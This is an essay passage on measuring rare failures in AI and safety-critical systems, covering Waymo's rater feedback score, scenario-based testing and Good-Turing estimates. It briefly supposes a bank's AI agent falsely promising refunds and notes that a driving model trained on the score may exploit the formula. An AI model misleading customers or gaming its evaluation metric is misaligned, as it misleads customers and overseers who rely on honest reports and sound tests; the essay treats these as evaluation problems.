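In the third row, the engineers have done everything right and the failure rate has fallen by 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small, reviewers would need to read about ten million random conversations from each version, which is ten months of traffic per version. In the last row, the agent still fails every known case, but customers encounter 40% fewer failures. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have contained about ten failures, around four of them from the five common types, so the team would have had a good idea of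 where to start.

### How Waymo turned raters' judgement into a score

In the bank's case, a reply either breaks the rule or doesn't. Driving is harder to score because several responses to a situation may be acceptable. If a scooter falls over in front of a car, the car might brake or pass it on either side. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of rare scenes for testing end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The dataset uses human ratings to score these paths.

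To see how rare such scenes are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model. The rules covered situations such as a cyclist losing control nearby, debris on the road or a person in uniform directing traffic. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. People then checked the results and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the driving. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, including a test set of 1,505 with hidden labels.

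That 0.03% measures how often the situations occur, not how often a car fails in them. Like other hand-written triggers, the rules could miss a scene in which the car's software failed to detect the important object. To compare datasets, the team had Google's Gemini score how rare each scene was, and its own dataset scored well above the others. But Gemini had also helped search for some of the scenes, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

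For each scene, raters watched the video and marked the moment when the car had to make a decision. A model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrowed them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters picked three of these, including at least one good one, and scored them. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults.

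On this scale, two minor faults lower the score as much as one safety fault. A path that was unsafe but otherwise fine could still score 8 out of 10, which is far too high if the fault is a collision. The bank's reviewers avoided this problem by grading severity separately.

The rater feedback score compares a new model's path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated path there is a box within which the new path counts as the same manoeuvre. At normal speeds, the box extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and back after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. The limits shrink as the car's starting speed falls below 11 metres a second, down to half size for a car that is barely moving. If s is the raters' score for a path, the new path earns

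s · 0.1^max(r − 1, 0),

where r is the larger of two ratios: the sideways distance divided by its limit, and the lengthwise distance divided by its limit. Inside the box r is at most 1, so the new path earns the full s. Outside, the score drops quickly, to a tenth of s at twice the limit. The calculation takes the best result among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

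Suppose raters gave 10 points for swerving round the scooter, and a model plans the same swerve. After 3 seconds its path is inside the box, so it earns 10. After 5 seconds it is 2.7 metres to one side of the rated path, 1.5 times the limit, so it earns 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If the other rated paths are too far away to raise the score, the final score is about 6.6.

The usual alternative is average distance error, the mean distance between the planned path and the recorded path. If the recorded car passed 2 metres to the left of the scooter, a model that passes 2 metres to the right is 4 metres off. A model that drives straight into the scooter is 2 metres off, so it scores better.

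Among 19 models that outside teams submitted, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between distance error and the rater feedback score. A model called WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a lower rater feedback score than most, while HMVLM had a worse distance error than many others but ranked near the top on rater feedback. The choice of metric therefore matters, but the evidence that the new one is better is weaker. In its favor, the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 on an internal test set as the researchers added training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene, all of which they expected to help. However, they did not compare the scores with how the models behave on a road, where other drivers would react.

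The minimum score of 4 also hides the worst driving. A model that copies a path rated 2 gets the same score as one that takes a sensible path no rater chose. Averaging hides low scores too. A model that scores 8.2 in nineteen scenes out of twenty and 4 in the other averages 7.99, the same as one that scores 7.99 every time. Poutine, the leading model with a detailed report, averaged 7.986, which could come from either pattern of scores.

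Poutine used the rater feedback score as its reward during training. A related model trained to reduce distance error scored 7.556, though the two models also differed in their training data. Training on a metric is a legitimate way to repair a model, but it makes the metric less reliable as a test, even on hidden scenes, because the model may have learned to exploit features of the formula, such as the size of the boxes. The score also can't be converted into an operational failure rate, because the scenes have no sampling weights.

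### What does finding more failures prove?

Most developers of driverless cars favour scenario-based testing, which puts the car in situations chosen for their difficulty, usually in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues argue that this lacks a statistical foundation. Testers can count the kinds of scenario they have covered and the failures they have found, but neither count measures the risk that remains when the car goes into service.

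Their argument draws on Adams's study of the faults that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Later accounts differ on how many of these were the "5,000-year" faults described earlier. Zhao and colleagues put them at over 60%. Hatton reports that about a third of the faults hardly ever caused a failure, and that around 2% caused most of the failures. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, also gives a third, but as a share of customers' reports. On any of these figures, repairing a great many faults may barely improve reliability.

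Fault counts can even mislead engineers about which parts of a system will fail in operation. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes two releases of a large commercial system in which nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in operation. Engineers had probably tested those modules thoroughly and removed their faults. Fenton and Neil lacked the data on testing effort needed to confirm this, and they don't claim that other systems behave the same way.

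Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare scenario-based testing with random testing, where scenarios come up as often as they do on the road. A car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real scenarios, and if a test reveals it, engineers remove it completely. After t random tests, the expected failure rate is

q(1 − q)^t,

because the fault survives only if every test misses it. If each scenario-based test has a chance d of revealing the fault, the expected rate is q(1 − d)^t. Scenario-based testing is therefore better exactly when d is greater than q, that is, when the testers' choice of scenarios really does make the fault more likely to appear.

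Whether scenario-based or random testing is more likely to find a fault depends on how common the affected scenarios are in real driving. Suppose testers can run 10,000 tests, and the fault appears in 1% of scenarios of one kind. Scenario-based testing that divides driving into 100 kinds of scenario and runs 100 tests of each has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the affected kind makes up 1 in 10,000 real scenarios, random testing includes it about once and has only a 1% chance. But if it makes up a fifth of real scenarios, random testing includes it about 2,000 times and will almost certainly find the fault.

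Random testing does better in the second case, where the fault causes 2,000 times as many failures. But real testers don't have to divide their tests evenly, and a team that ran more tests on common situations would do better than this model predicts. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that neither method is always better.

The main objection to the argument from Adams's data is that it treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose one fault misprints a receipt every five years and another kills somebody once in 5,000 years. The first causes 1,000 times as many failures, but repairing the second does more good because a death is more than 1,000 times as bad as a misprint.

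Safety standards support the same conclusion. Ladkin notes that, for the most critical systems, the international standard for safety-critical electronics allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the one for aircraft software allows at most one in a billion hours. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on average, or about 44 million hours, would break either limit by itself if its failures were dangerous. Ladkin also estimates that statistical testing can find only faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours. Random testing has practically no chance of finding a 5,000-year fault, so finding the dangerous ones requires a deliberate search.

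A targeted search is the better way to find rare faults that could kill, but a long list of repaired faults is poor evidence that a system has become more reliable. One could apply Zhao and colleagues' formulas to fatal crashes alone, because "failure" in them can mean any safety event. That would account for severity, but fatal crashes are so rare that q would be very hard to measure.

### When to stop searching

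No test can show that a team has found every type of failure, but a random sample can show how much the unseen types matter. Suppose reviewers have collected 300 failures at random from operation, and 15 of them belong to types that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next failure is of a new type at

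15/300 = 5%.

This is because 15 of the 300 failures are of a type that appears only once, so each of them is new compared with the other 299. Since the estimate rests on only 15 cases, its error is at least a quarter of its value.

With 1,000 failures a month, the bank could expect about 50 of unseen types. On average, it would take 20 more failures to find the next new type, which means reading 20,000 more random conversations at one failure per 1,000. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how bad the unseen failures might be, which the estimate doesn't measure. At 5%, a team might stop searching for misprints but carry on if a new type of failure could leave a stolen card active. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that when testers stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept, not on how many kinds of scenario the testers have covered.

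The number also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. If the team counted every tool and every language as a separate type, many more types would appear only once. Clusters also distort the number, because one server fault can add a hundred copies of the same failure and make the list look more complete than it is.

Targeted sampling invalidates the simple formula. At best, 15/300 is then the chance that the next failure found by the same filter is of a new type, and a filter keeps finding the types it was built for. If the search uses earlier results to choose later cases, as DeepEST and adaptive stress testing do, the formula doesn't give even that chance, because each draw comes from a different distribution.

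An analyst who knows the sampling weights can correct the estimate by adding up weights instead of counting cases. Suppose a targeted sample contains 297 failures from flagged cases, which count 10 times each, and three from unflagged cases, which count 990 times each. Together they represent 5,940 failures in operation. If 13 of the flagged failures and two of the unflagged ones are the only examples of their types, those 15 represent 130 + 1,980 = 2,110 failures. The chance that the next failure in operation is of a new type is therefore about 36%, compared with the 5% given by the unweighted count (15 of 300). The corrected figure depends almost entirely on the two unflagged cases, so the team should read more unflagged conversations before relying on it.

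### Why a repair makes old estimates stale

Repairing a system can also change how people use it. When the bank's old agent falsely promised a refund, most customers went away satisfied for a few days. The repaired agent tells them it can't confirm the refund, and many ask again an hour later. Suppose these repeat requests rise from 100 to 2,000 per million conversations, and the agent pays the refund twice in 2% of them. The repair removes 50 failures per million conversations, but double refunds rise from 2 to 40, so total failures fall from 52 to 40.

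Replaying last month's conversations would have predicted a fall from 52 to 2, because the recordings contain few repeat requests. The filter for tool errors would also miss the double refunds, because both payments go through without an error.

New rules for operators can have the same effect. Suppose a robotaxi company tells its remote assistants to treat any bus they're unsure about as a school bus that is loading. Fewer cars will pass stopped school buses illegally, but more will wait behind ordinary buses, and other drivers will swerve around them. A rule can also change which questions assistants receive. Now that Waymo's staff can mark a region as having lost power, its cars there no longer need to request help with dead traffic signals, so an error rate measured on December's requests doesn't describe the assistants' current work.

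Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show how much evidence can be lost when a system is changed. If engineers notice every failure and immediately repair the fault behind it, a fault that causes λ failures an hour survives t hours of use with probability e^(−λt). It therefore adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This amount is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. Faults that cause failures more often have probably been repaired already, and rarer ones add little. After 10,000 hours of use, each original fault adds at most one expected failure per 27,000 hours or so.

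If a repair introduces a new fault, the operating time counted for that fault starts at zero. After one hour, the limit on what the fault can add to the failure rate is one failure in 2.7 hours. The limit also resets when people begin to use the software for something new. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that such setbacks matter little once the software has run for much longer than it had before the repair. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day gathers 420,000 hours in two weeks, which lowers the limit for a new fault to one failure in about 1.1 million hours.

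This recovery covers only the situations the cars encounter in those two weeks, which may not include a blackout. It also requires someone to notice every failure, and a customer who receives a refund twice may not report it.

After a release, the team can sometimes reuse the failure rates it measured earlier. Within days, software can recount from unlabelled logs how often each class of situation occurs. The old failure rate for a class still holds where the system behaves as it did before, so reviewers need to label new cases only where the repair changed the behaviour. If the bank had already known that its agent paid twice in 2% of repeat requests, counting those requests in the first week would have revealed the problem before anybody read a conversation.
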